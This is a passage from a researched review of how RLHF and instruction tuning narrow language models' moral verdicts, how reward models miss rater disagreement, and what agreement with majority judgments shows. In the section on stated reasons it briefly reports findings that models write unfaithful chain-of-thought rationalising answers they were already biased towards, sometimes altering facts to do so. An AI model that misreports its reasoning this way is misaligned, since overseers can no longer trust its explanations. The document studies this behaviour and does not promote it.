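Training always makes the model more likely to give the majority answer, but the model may still give the minority answer more often. For example, a model that gives the majority answer 1% of the time before training with a β of 0.1 still gives the minority answer 63% of the time afterwards.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In their analysis, this happens when the starting model is completely one-sided, because a reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however many raters like it. The trained model keeps giving the starting model's most likely reply, which may not be the one most raters prefer. A low β is a separate cause of uniform answers and, unlike a one-sided starting model, consistently favours the majority.

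Xiao and colleagues tested how one-sided starting models are by drawing two replies to each prompt from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and OPT (1.3 billion). One reply was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences between them were much more moderate. Differences in length may explain this, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.6, a reply that is ten tokens longer is about 165 times less probable.

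This is good evidence about whole replies but weak evidence about moral verdicts. A model can call an act acceptable in thousands of wordings, and the probability of that verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Two particular replies can therefore differ enormously in probability even if the model gives each verdict the same probability.

### What the calculation assumes

The 98% figure assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps, and Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI stops early partly to avoid that optimum. Stopping early keeps the model closer to its starting point but does not change the optimum that training moves it towards.

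Overfitting can also make the effect worse. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that usually only one person judges each pair of replies. The data therefore record a vote of 1 to 0 even when a larger group would split 60 to 40. A model can still learn the 60/40 split if it generalises across many similar pairs. If it memorises each pair instead, the fitted difference in reward grows without limit, because the logarithm of 1 to 0 odds is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO typically overfits, with implied rewards that tend towards infinity.

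The example also has only two answers. With three answers that deserve 40%, 30% and 30% on the Bradley-Terry scale, an even start and a β of 0.1 would raise the first from 40% to 90%, although most people wanted something else. When different people rank the answers differently, the highest reward may not even go to the majority's favourite. Gölz and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry rewards follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins its comparisons. Consider three pieces of advice about a friend who has lied:

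- 51% of raters prefer "confront them" to "wait", and "wait" to "let it go".
- 49% prefer "wait" to "let it go", and "let it go" to "confront them".

If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, "confront them" wins 51% of its comparisons and "wait" wins 74.5%. The reward model therefore scores "wait" higher, although a majority would rather confront the friend. The claim that RLHF favours the majority answer is strictly true only when there are two answers to choose between.

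The last assumption is that raters judge the verdict itself, but developers don't usually ask them to do that. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A rater could easily prefer a reply for being kinder or better explained, even if they rejected its verdict.

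Most of the disagreements between raters in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) were of this kind. The researchers examined samples from two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Reply length was a factor in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an unclear request was a factor in 20% and 22%. A choice between complying and refusing was a factor in only 5% and 4%.

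If both replies give the same verdict, the votes don't show which verdict raters prefer, which fits the small shifts that Bhatia and colleagues found with ordinary preference data. But a preference for tone can unintentionally change the model's verdict. Suppose raters favour warm replies by 60 to 40, and the warm replies happen to say "acceptable". If the model starts out giving each verdict half the time and β is 0.1, it would end up saying "acceptable" 98% of the time, even though raters had voted on tone and not on the wedding.

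### Reward models that miss disagreement

So far the reward model has known that the vote was 60/40. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do. In MultiPref, four people had judged each pair of replies, and in HelpSteer2 three to five had. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every rater's label. They then measured how strongly each model favoured whichever reply it scored higher, where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means certainty:

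| Dataset and training labels | Raters agreed | Raters split | Raters split strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority label | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| MultiPref, every label | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.690 |
| HelpSteer2, majority label | 0.751 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.694 |

A pair of replies is strongly split when some raters significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other. On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident about these pairs as about pairs on which raters agreed, and on HelpSteer2 they were only slightly less so. Training on every label made the models less confident overall but did not help them distinguish the split pairs. When Zhang and colleagues used the size of the reward difference to identify those pairs, all of these models did slightly worse than chance.

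An overconfident reward model makes the sharpening worse. If it assigns a preference probability of 0.80 to a reply that only 60% of people prefer, the difference in reward between the two replies is 1.39 instead of 0.405. Even if the model initially chose both replies equally often and β were 1, after training it would choose them 80% and 20% of the time.

The small panels of raters may make the reward models look worse than they are. If 80% of the public prefers one reply, four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous only 41% of the time, so most people agree on some of the "split" pairs. This explains the strong splits less convincingly, because the MultiPref models were most confident on those, but that result comes from only 74 pairs.

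Padmakumar and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different method. For 150 pairs of replies from six datasets, they asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each reply, then compared the estimates with the predictions of a popular open reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several valid ones. The estimates are only a rough check because they are guesses about other people's preferences, not actual votes.

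### Narrowing before any reward

Li and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues with an early observation that models trained with RLHF have much narrower outputs. To find out when this happens, they trained three Pythia models and a Llama model on Anthropic's preference data and measured perplexity at each stage. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step. Each model continued sentences that tend to draw toxic text, and the researchers calculated the perplexity of what it wrote:

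| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

PPO and DPO both started from the instruction-tuned model, so the last two columns show alternative final steps. Instruction tuning accounted for at least three quarters of the total fall in the smallest and largest Pythia models, but about 40% in the middle one. In Llama, it accounted for between 40% and 65%, depending on whether PPO or DPO followed.

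Instruction tuning uses no rewards or β, so the mechanism described above can't explain this part of the narrowing. Training on the replies that raters preferred, as Li and colleagues did, should not by itself erase the minority answer. If raters chose the "acceptable" reply in 60% of such pairs, a model that imitated the chosen replies exactly would also answer "acceptable" 60% of the time. A more likely cause is that replies from a single kind of assistant vary less than the web text the base model learned from.

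The measurements also have little to do with moral verdicts. Perplexity reflects how predictable the wording is, and a model's wording can become more uniform while its verdicts remain divided. The differences between model sizes may not mean much either, since the learning rate for instruction tuning was 50 times lower for the largest Pythia model than for the smallest.

### Serving the average user

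Users often want a model to give the majority answer more often than raters do. If 90% of raters get a sum right and 10% get it wrong, a model that copied the split would be wrong one time in ten. The same applies to moral questions when the dissenting votes are careless mistakes. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and ask for answers that match the split only when a question has no single correct answer.

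One can argue for giving the majority answer even on a real dilemma. Suppose each user gets a utility of 1 from the verdict they agree with and 0 from the other. If users split 60/40, always giving the majority answer yields an average utility of 0.60, while giving each answer as often as people do yields $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support of averaging utilities this way. Under standard axioms of rational choice, if society treats everyone symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its preferences must follow the sum of individual utilities.

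Gölz and colleagues asked whether RLHF even achieves a high average when users differ. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Each user values every reply between 0 and 1, and chooses between two replies by a Bradley-Terry formula with a constant $\kappa$, which measures how reliably people pick the reply they value more. (The literature on distortion also calls this constant β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.)

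The probability that a user prefers reply $x$ to reply $y$ is then

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

where $u$ is that user's utility. If each user judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large, because votes hide how much people care. For example, let $\kappa$ be 5, and suppose a fifth of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the rest value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks B 62% of the time, so the overall vote is a tie. Yet A is worth about 2.5 times as much as B on average.

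RLHF can do far worse than this limit, with a distortion that grows exponentially in $\kappa$. In the example that Gölz and colleagues construct, raters mostly compare two candidate replies with a third that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons better than the rare direct one between the two candidates, and ranks the candidates in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the third reply rare, so training puts nearly all the probability on the much less useful candidate.

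*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a mismatch between the replies that raters compare and those that the starting model gives. In a representative setting, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards grows roughly as $\kappa B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions of replies. When the distributions match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

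This is a substantial defence of RLHF when developers collect votes on their own model's replies. It applies less directly when they reuse public data, as Li and colleagues did when they trained Pythia on replies from Anthropic's models. At a $\kappa$ of 5, even the best method can lose about 60% of the achievable average utility, so a method "near the best possible" can still be far from perfect.

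Maximising average utility is also different from representing the spread of opinion. On the 60/40 dilemma, a model that always gives the majority answer has a distortion of 1, the best possible score, while one that gives each answer as often as the public does scores $0.60/0.52$, or about 1.15. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which two equally large groups want opposite answers. Every fixed mix of the two answers has an average utility of one half, so a model that always sides with one group scores the same as one that gives each answer half the time. A model that knew each user's group could raise the average to 1 by giving each user the answer their group prefers, but no user would learn from its answer that half the public disagreed.

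## Agreement with the majority verdict and the reasons behind it

Chat models agree with the majority on clear moral cases more often than their base models do, and the best chat models now match a small panel of annotators almost as well as another annotator would. The evidence on dilemmas that divide people is older, and in the one usable comparison, agreement fell after RLHF. Models also tend to give different reasons from people for the same verdict, and philosophers dispute whether the majority verdict is a sensible target.

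### Clear cases before and after post-training

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) gave four open base models and their chat versions 2,024 claims to mark as true or false, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The claims came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. The Llama 3.1 chat models matched the human label about 8 percentage points more often than the base models, and the Mistral and OLMo 2 chat models also beat their base models. Chat models also did better than base models on ETHICS items.

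Part of this gain may come from learning to answer questions rather than from learning morality. The 8-billion-parameter Llama base model did barely better than chance when it judged one claim at a time. Alizadeh and colleagues then had the base models label all the claims together, without any human labels. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time. It removes contradictions and usually keeps a change only if the base model can then predict each label better from the others. For every model, the final labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time, more often than the chat models' answers did.

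The base models therefore already held much of the information that chat models use. The comparison somewhat favours the base models, since the algorithm can use many other items when it labels each one. But chat models that saw many labelled examples improved only slightly, so the extra items alone don't explain the result. The ETHICS items have also been online since 2020, and the base models may have seen some of them with their labels. The gains varied a lot by type of question. The Mistral base model rose from 67% to 96% on everyday wrongs, but only from 49% to 60% on comparisons of well-being.

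### MoCa and the stories that divide people

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, tested models on harder material: 62 moral stories from four psychology papers. In one, a virus threatens to paralyse four patients, and the bone marrow of a fifth could save them, but the procedure would paralyse the fifth. The researchers asked 25 people about each story, and each person answered yes or no to whether the act was permissible. They then sorted the stories into three classes:

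- "yes", if more than 60% of people said yes (23 stories)
- "no", if fewer than 40% did (10 stories)
- "ambiguous", for everything in between (29 stories)

They sorted each model's probability of "yes" in the same way and counted how often the model's answer fell in the same class as the people's. The AUC in the table below is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a random story from the "yes" class than to a random story from the "no" class, so guessing would give 0.50. The average error is the average gap between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said "yes".

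| Model | Agreement, with 95% interval | AUC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-v2 (instruction-tuned) | 32.3% ± 8.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| davinci-v3 (RLHF) | 20.2% ± 7.3 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.3% ± 8.9 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 41.9% ± 8.9 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Nie and colleagues warn against comparing the first two models with the last two, so the agreement column is not reliable evidence of a decline followed by a recovery. The davinci models are completion models whose token probabilities were available, and the researchers classed their answers as "ambiguous" only if the probability of "yes" lay between 40% and 60%. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 are chat models whose probabilities were not available. The researchers took one answer from each and treated it as certain, but they also told the model that it could say "not sure", which they scored as 50% and therefore counted as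 ambiguous.

The drop from davinci-v2 to davinci-v3 is then the only evidence in the table about RLHF, and it is weak. The two intervals overlap, and they may be too narrow. A score of 20.2% is 12.5 of 62 stories, so the researchers probably scored each story twice, and the intervals are about as wide as they would be for 124 independent answers. With 62 independent answers, the interval for davinci-v2 would be closer to ±12 points. On a separate set of 144 stories about what caused an event, agreement rose slightly between the same two models, from 37.8% to 41.3%. In its list of contributions, *MoCa* nevertheless credits RLHF with better alignment in general.

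The AUC fell much less than the agreement score did, so davinci-v3 could still separate approved acts from rejected ones about as well as its predecessor. The average error changed most. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random with complete confidence would have an average error of 0.50, about the same as davinci-v3. A model that confidently answered "no" to nearly everything would also have about that error, and would agree with people on about 16% of the stories. A drift towards a confident "no" would account for most of the drop and would fit the bias that Cheung and colleagues later found in chat models, but the totals are not enough to confirm it.

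### How the ambiguous class changes the score

Of the 62 stories, 29 are ambiguous, so a model that never answers "not sure" can match people on at most 33, or 53%. GPT-4 matched people on 26 stories, or 41.9%. If it never answered "not sure", all 26 were clear stories, and its agreement on the clear stories was 79%. A program that answered "ambiguous" every time would score 47%, higher than every model in the study.

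Sampling error can also put a story in the wrong class. If 65% of the public would approve of an act, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 25 people would put the story in the ambiguous class. Some of the stories that count against a decisive model may therefore have a clear majority among the public.

A model can score higher on this test without better moral judgment. The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that raised agreement, and the most effective ones described the person answering as a consequentialist or utilitarian. With such prompts, agreement rose from 32.3% to 40.4% for davinci-v2 and from 20.2% to 33.3% for davinci-v3. But their AUCs fell to 0.46 and 0.50, so the models could no longer tell the approved stories from the rejected ones. The prompts probably raised agreement by making the models say "yes" more often, since "yes" is the more common of the two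 clear answers. People don't reason in this consequentialist way. When asked whether it was permissible to kill five children in an orphanage to save hundreds of others during the Second World War, they overwhelmingly said no.

Models are also more likely to hedge when the prompt invites them to. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) reused the 43 *MoCa* moral stories on which neither answer had won more than 70% of the votes, along with other contested questions. Models often stayed neutral when the prompt listed neutrality as an option, but GPT-4o usually picked a side in a trial without that option. Models were also much more likely to take a side when judging two written answers than when answering a question themselves, even though the judging prompt allowed a tie.

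Scores on this kind of test have remained low. When Sauter and Schirmer applied *MoCa*'s three classes to their 20 dilemmas, DeepSeek V3 agreed with people on 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%.

### Which features moved the verdicts

*MoCa* also measured factor weights, here the change in the probability of "yes" when a story has a given feature. This gives a better idea than the totals of how models and people differ:

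- People were readier to approve of harm when the person acting would also be saved. The smallest GPT-3 models shared this tendency, but davinci-v3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 leaned the other way and favoured acts that helped only others.
- GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1 were much more permissive than the other models about harm that would have happened anyway.
- Psychologists have found that people object more to harm done by direct physical force, such as pushing someone. Only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 showed the same pattern.
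- People usually find harm easier to accept as a side effect than as the means to a good end. No model showed a clear preference of this kind.

The first result is consistent with an effect of RLHF, but Claude v1, also trained with RLHF, seemed to favour acts that saved the person acting. Nie and colleagues plausibly suggest that the shift may arise because people often act in their own interest but want others to be altruistic, so raters may reward selflessness they would not practise themselves. They add that a selfless machine may be preferable to one whose judgments match people's.

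These weights are less reliable than those from the Moral Machine, which varied its features at random. The *MoCa* stories came from existing experiments, so two features may often occur together, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates could be biased. Misreading the stories does not seem to explain the differences, at least for the larger models. In a sample of ten moral stories on which GPT-4 disagreed with people, it never got the facts wrong in its explanations. The researchers concluded from such explanations that the larger models tended to make the same passive choice whatever the circumstances.

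### Agreement in 2026

On clearer questions, the best chat models now agree with the majority verdict about as often as people agree with one another. Machidon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the majority's verdict on 88.9% of their ETHICS-derived items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. The human annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time.

The models were compared with a majority and the people with other individuals, so these figures measure different things even though they look equal. If three people choose between two labels and any two of them agree 88.1% of the time, all three must agree on about 82% of the items. Each member then sides with the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote helps to form it. A fourth person with no vote would match the majority on between 88% and 93% of items, with the lower figure applying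 if the disagreements all fall on a few evenly divided items and the higher one if they are spread thinly over many. The three models are at the bottom of this range, which is still a strong result.

Model size seems to help too. Google's open Gemma model agreed with the majority on 78.5% of items at 12 billion parameters and 85.9% at 27 billion, which looks like the slow improvement with size seen in the Moral Machine studies. But the whole gain came from one of the five kinds of question:

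| Gemma's agreement with the majority | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Deontology | 81.6% | 88.8% |
| Justice | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Virtue ethics | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Average of these four | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Utilitarianism | 50.5% | 87.9% |

The smaller Gemma performed at about chance on the utilitarian items, which require choosing the better of two options, A or B. The format may have caused more difficulty than the ethics, since small models can be very sensitive to answer labels. GaMS, a related pair of models tuned for Slovene, scored 79.9% at 12 billion parameters and 80.0% at 27 billion.

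Machidon and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results show how closely such models agree with human moral judgments but not how post-training affected that agreement.

### The same verdict for a different reason

The annotators and models also chose the reasons for their verdicts from a list. For everyday wrongs, they could select any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises, telling the truth and showing respect. Machidon and colleagues scored the overlap between two answers as the number of principles both answers included, divided by the number at least one answer included. If one person selects harm and respect and another selects harm and promises, the overlap is one third.

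| Type of reason | Between people | Between frontier models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense morality | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse, deontology | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The first two rows show overlap, and the last two show how often both sides picked the same single reason. Models overlap less with people than people do with one another, but the difference is fairly small, at 0.07 for commonsense principles and 0.03 for principles in deontology. Reasons also vary quite a bit among people. The frontier models resemble one another much more than people resemble one another or the models, so the reasons given by three of these models are not three independent opinions.

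The differences are also systematic. On the deontology items, people most often classed an excuse as "irrelevant" to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

For example, in one item a person is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and replies that they don't have to because they stole the car. All three annotators rejected the excuse, and so did every model. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether its driver owes the toll. Every model described it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but doesn't answer the question about the toll.

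The difference in reasons does not change the verdict on this item. But suppose the driver had borrowed the car with permission and offered that as the excuse. Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant would reject this one too, while a model that relied on the wrongness of theft could accept it, because nothing was stolen. Two judges who agree on every item in a test can still disagree on the next case if their reasons differ.

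The question format probably exaggerates this contrast, because it allowed only one answer, and an excuse can be both irrelevant and an admission of wrongdoing. Only three people answered each item, from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background. A model's agreement with the majority also does not predict how closely its reasons match people's reasons. Claude and Gemini had nearly identical agreement scores, but Gemini's pattern of reasons was considerably further from the human one.

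### Whether the stated reason did the work

A model's stated reason may not have caused its verdict, and Machidon and colleagues treat the reasons they collected only as what the models expressed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models often wrote reasoning to support an answer they were already biased towards, and sometimes changed the facts between two versions of a question to do so.

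Samway and colleagues found that the reasons models gave before deciding whom to save correlated much more closely with their choices than the explanations they gave afterwards. This would be expected if the earlier reasoning influenced the choice, but it could also happen if a model already inclined to save more people wrote more about numbers. Samway and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the reasoning caused the choice.

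The reasons a model gives can also be a matter of style. Kasat and colleagues found nearly the same high-minded explanations in models tuned with RLHF, models tuned for code and models with only instruction tuning. Asking the models to think step by step or play a role made no significant difference. If explanations barely vary with training or prompt, they are unlikely to reveal much about how a particular model reached its verdict.

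People's explanations have the same weakness. In one influential psychological account, which Sauter and Schirmer use to design their dilemmas, moral approval comes mainly from immediate emotion rather than deliberation. A mismatch between the reasons people and models list could therefore overstate or understate the difference in what actually determines their verdicts. Changing one feature of a case and seeing whether the verdict changes is a better test, because it does not rely on self-reports. The factor weights in *MoCa* are an early attempt at this.

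### What matching verdicts can prove

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers put far too much weight on verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference answer. Only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. About half included prompts for justifications, but none tested whether the justifications were the actual grounds for the verdicts.

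Their first objection is that most test scenarios leave out the hard part, which is picking out the morally relevant facts. A two-sentence story about a broken promise mentions the promise because it matters. A model acting for someone has to notice the promise among hundreds of emails, and a test score on such stories is poor evidence that it would.

They also deny that most difficult moral questions have a correct answer that a test could use. Reasonable people disagree about them, and taking a vote does not turn disagreement into truth. Votes can even produce contradictions. Suppose that skipping a wedding is wrong only if the guest had promised to go and had no good excuse, and that three annotators judge the case like this:

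| | Had promised? | No good excuse? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | yes | yes | yes |
| Second annotator | yes | no | no |
| Third annotator | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator's answers are consistent, but the majority answers to the three questions are that the guest promised to go, had no good excuse and did nothing wrong. A model that matched the majority on all three would score 100% even though its answers contradict each other.

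Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them adequately, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This better describes what people want from an adviser, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. Broad human agreement is the obvious guide, and the researchers themselves make an exception for extreme cases. Tests of clear cases, such as ETHICS, therefore remain useful for catching unreasonable models, although a high score shows only that a model meets a minimum standard.

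In a 2026 *Nature* paper, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities also argue that current tests fail to prove moral competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the researchers think such proof matters before anyone relies on a model for tasks such as allocating organ transplants, because competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale.

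Flaws in the tests can also lead researchers to underrate models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, which scores a model's analysis of a dilemma against a checklist written by philosophers. On 100 of the dilemmas, three frontier models covered only 68% to 72% of the checklist, weighted by importance. But when the models wrote their own checklists, as the philosophers had, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Their original analyses had left out many considerations because an essay doesn't need to list everything.

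This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the new measure may be too easy. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 86.2% on it, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%, even though its essays had done far worse. A long enough list will include most of what matters in a dilemma, but a competent judge also has to decide what matters most.

### What the majority stands for

The value of agreeing with the majority depends partly on why the annotators were consulted. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the raters whose preferences train a model. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide. Coyne is writing about training, but the same distinction applies to annotators whose judgments are used to test a model.

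If raters are there to apply the designers' judgment, the majority verdict has no authority of its own. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. On this view, a majority vote only averages out raters' mistakes, and the designers may overrule it whenever they think it is wrong. Agreement with the general public would matter only if the designers wanted it.

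If raters provide evidence about a fact, the majority is worth a great deal. Suppose three raters each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right 89.6% of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Larger panels do better still. But when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less accurate. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. The argument for majorities is also weaker when raters share a background and therefore make the same mistakes. And it assumes that the questions have correct answers, which Snoswell and colleagues deny for most hard moral questions.

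Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether it finds a joke offensive. A majority label is then the wrong measure, because the researcher wants to know how opinions are split. For the same reason, Coyne advises against removing raters who disagree with the others.

On the third view, a majority can settle a question without being right about it, as an elected parliament can. Majority rule is a common way to resolve disagreements fairly, though some philosophers doubt that it is fair to groups that always lose. The raters' authority depends on who they are, so Coyne requires a random or representative sample of the population. Coyne also requires that the designers have agreed to be bound by the result, and few panels meet either condition.

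Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of question. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard could settle the question, raters' judgments cannot be evidence of the right answer, so the choice is between the designers' judgment and a legitimate public vote. Many moral dilemmas are arguably like this. The three annotators who judged each item for Machidon and colleagues represent neither a developer nor a public, so a model's agreement with two of them on such a dilemma shows very little.

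## How much human moral disagreement survives training

Post-training makes a model's own answers much more uniform than people's, and the mismatch is usually largest on questions that divide people evenly. But the model retains much of its information about how people disagree. A chat model that gives the same verdict every time can often estimate fairly well how many people would reject that verdict. It may also describe several views in one reply, where a base model would spread them over many replies.

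### Survey answers before and after training

For their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions on two sets of multiple-choice questions. GlobalOpinionQA collects questions from international surveys, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable, and the researchers used the 741 answered in both the United States and Japan. The Machine Personality Inventory has people rate how accurately each of 120 descriptions, such as having a vivid imagination, fits them.

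The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. To get base models to reply with a letter, they put three worked examples before each question, chose the example answers at random, and averaged over five such prompts. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge.

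They also repeated the calculation after shuffling each model's probabilities among the answer options. Shuffling keeps the entropy the same but destroys any information about which answer is popular. The table gives the results for Americans on GlobalOpinionQA, with the base model's figure first:

| Base model and tuned version | Distance from Americans | Distance after shuffling | Entropy (Americans: 0.99) |
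|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.45, 0.50 | 1.38, 1.15 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.62 | 1.38, 0.67 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.66 | 1.20, 0.61 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.67 | 1.19, 0.51 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.36, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.61 | 1.40, 0.81 |
| GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.59 | 1.24, 0.76 |

Every tuned model was farther from Americans than its base model. Japanese and American answers were 0.26 apart, and even the best base model was farther from Americans than that. Alpaca and Tulu had only instruction tuning, while the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models also went through RLHF. Tulu moved about as far as the RLHF models did, so instruction tuning alone can cause a shift of this size.

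Shuffling increased every distance, so all the models could predict to some extent which answers are popular. But the gap between the base and tuned versions was at least as wide after shuffling as before. For the larger Llama 2, it was 0.16 both times. The tuned models' narrower spread of answers is therefore enough to explain the whole increase in distance on these questions, and they seem to have predicted the popular answers about as well as their base models did. This is a rough calculation, because Jensen-Shannon distances don't add up exactly. Sorensen and colleagues concluded only that entropy explains some of the similarity between models and people.

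The base models' answers were more spread out than Americans' answers, while those of every tuned model except Alpaca were more concentrated. Alpaca's entropy was closer to the human figure than LLaMA's, yet its distance from the human answers was slightly larger. A model that can't predict which answers people favour is less likely to score badly if its answers are more spread out than people's, so a base model can score well partly because of that spread.

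On the personality questions, for example, the larger Llama 2 base model was at a distance of 0.42 with or without shuffling, so its answers apparently carried no information about which answers are common. It was still closer to people than its chat version, which was at 0.46. The base model was closer in every family except GPT-3, where the distances were 0.60 for the base model and 0.44 for GPT-3.5. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that pair because they could not confirm that OpenAI had made one from the other.

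### Gains on agreed questions and losses on divided ones

A larger and newer comparison found that the effect of post-training depends on how divided people are. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 13 matched pairs on questions from 20 datasets, which include the Moral Machine as well as opinion surveys, risky choices and personality tests. Their score for a question is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{d}{\bar d_{\text{even}}}\right)$$

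where $d$ is the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's, and $\bar d_{\text{even}}$ is the average distance, over the whole dataset, of a model that spreads its answers evenly. An even spread therefore scores zero on average and a perfect model scores 100.

On questions where people largely agreed, the chat models scored up to 40 points higher than their base models. The advantage shrank steadily as the entropy of the human answers rose ($r = -0.94$). It disappeared at about 80% of the maximum entropy, above which the base models did better. On a yes-or-no question, that threshold is a split of about 76 to 24, so post-training stopped helping once roughly a quarter of people dissented.

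Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. They estimate that post-training adds 6.46 points directly, probably because the model follows instructions better, and subtracts 1.74 points by narrowing the model's answers. These estimates come from a statistical analysis of existing models, not from an experiment that changed entropy alone. They are consistent with the mathematics of preference tuning, which can turn a modest majority into near certainty.

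The result probably overstates how well the base models understand divided questions, for the same reason as in the roadmap experiment. Suppose $\bar d_{\text{even}}$ is 0.25 for some dataset. On a question that splits people 50 to 50, an even spread has a distance of zero and scores 100, while on one that splits them 95 to 5, its distance is 0.45 and it scores −80. A base model that spread its answers evenly on every question would therefore score very well on divided questions without understanding them. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so base models were not far from doing this.

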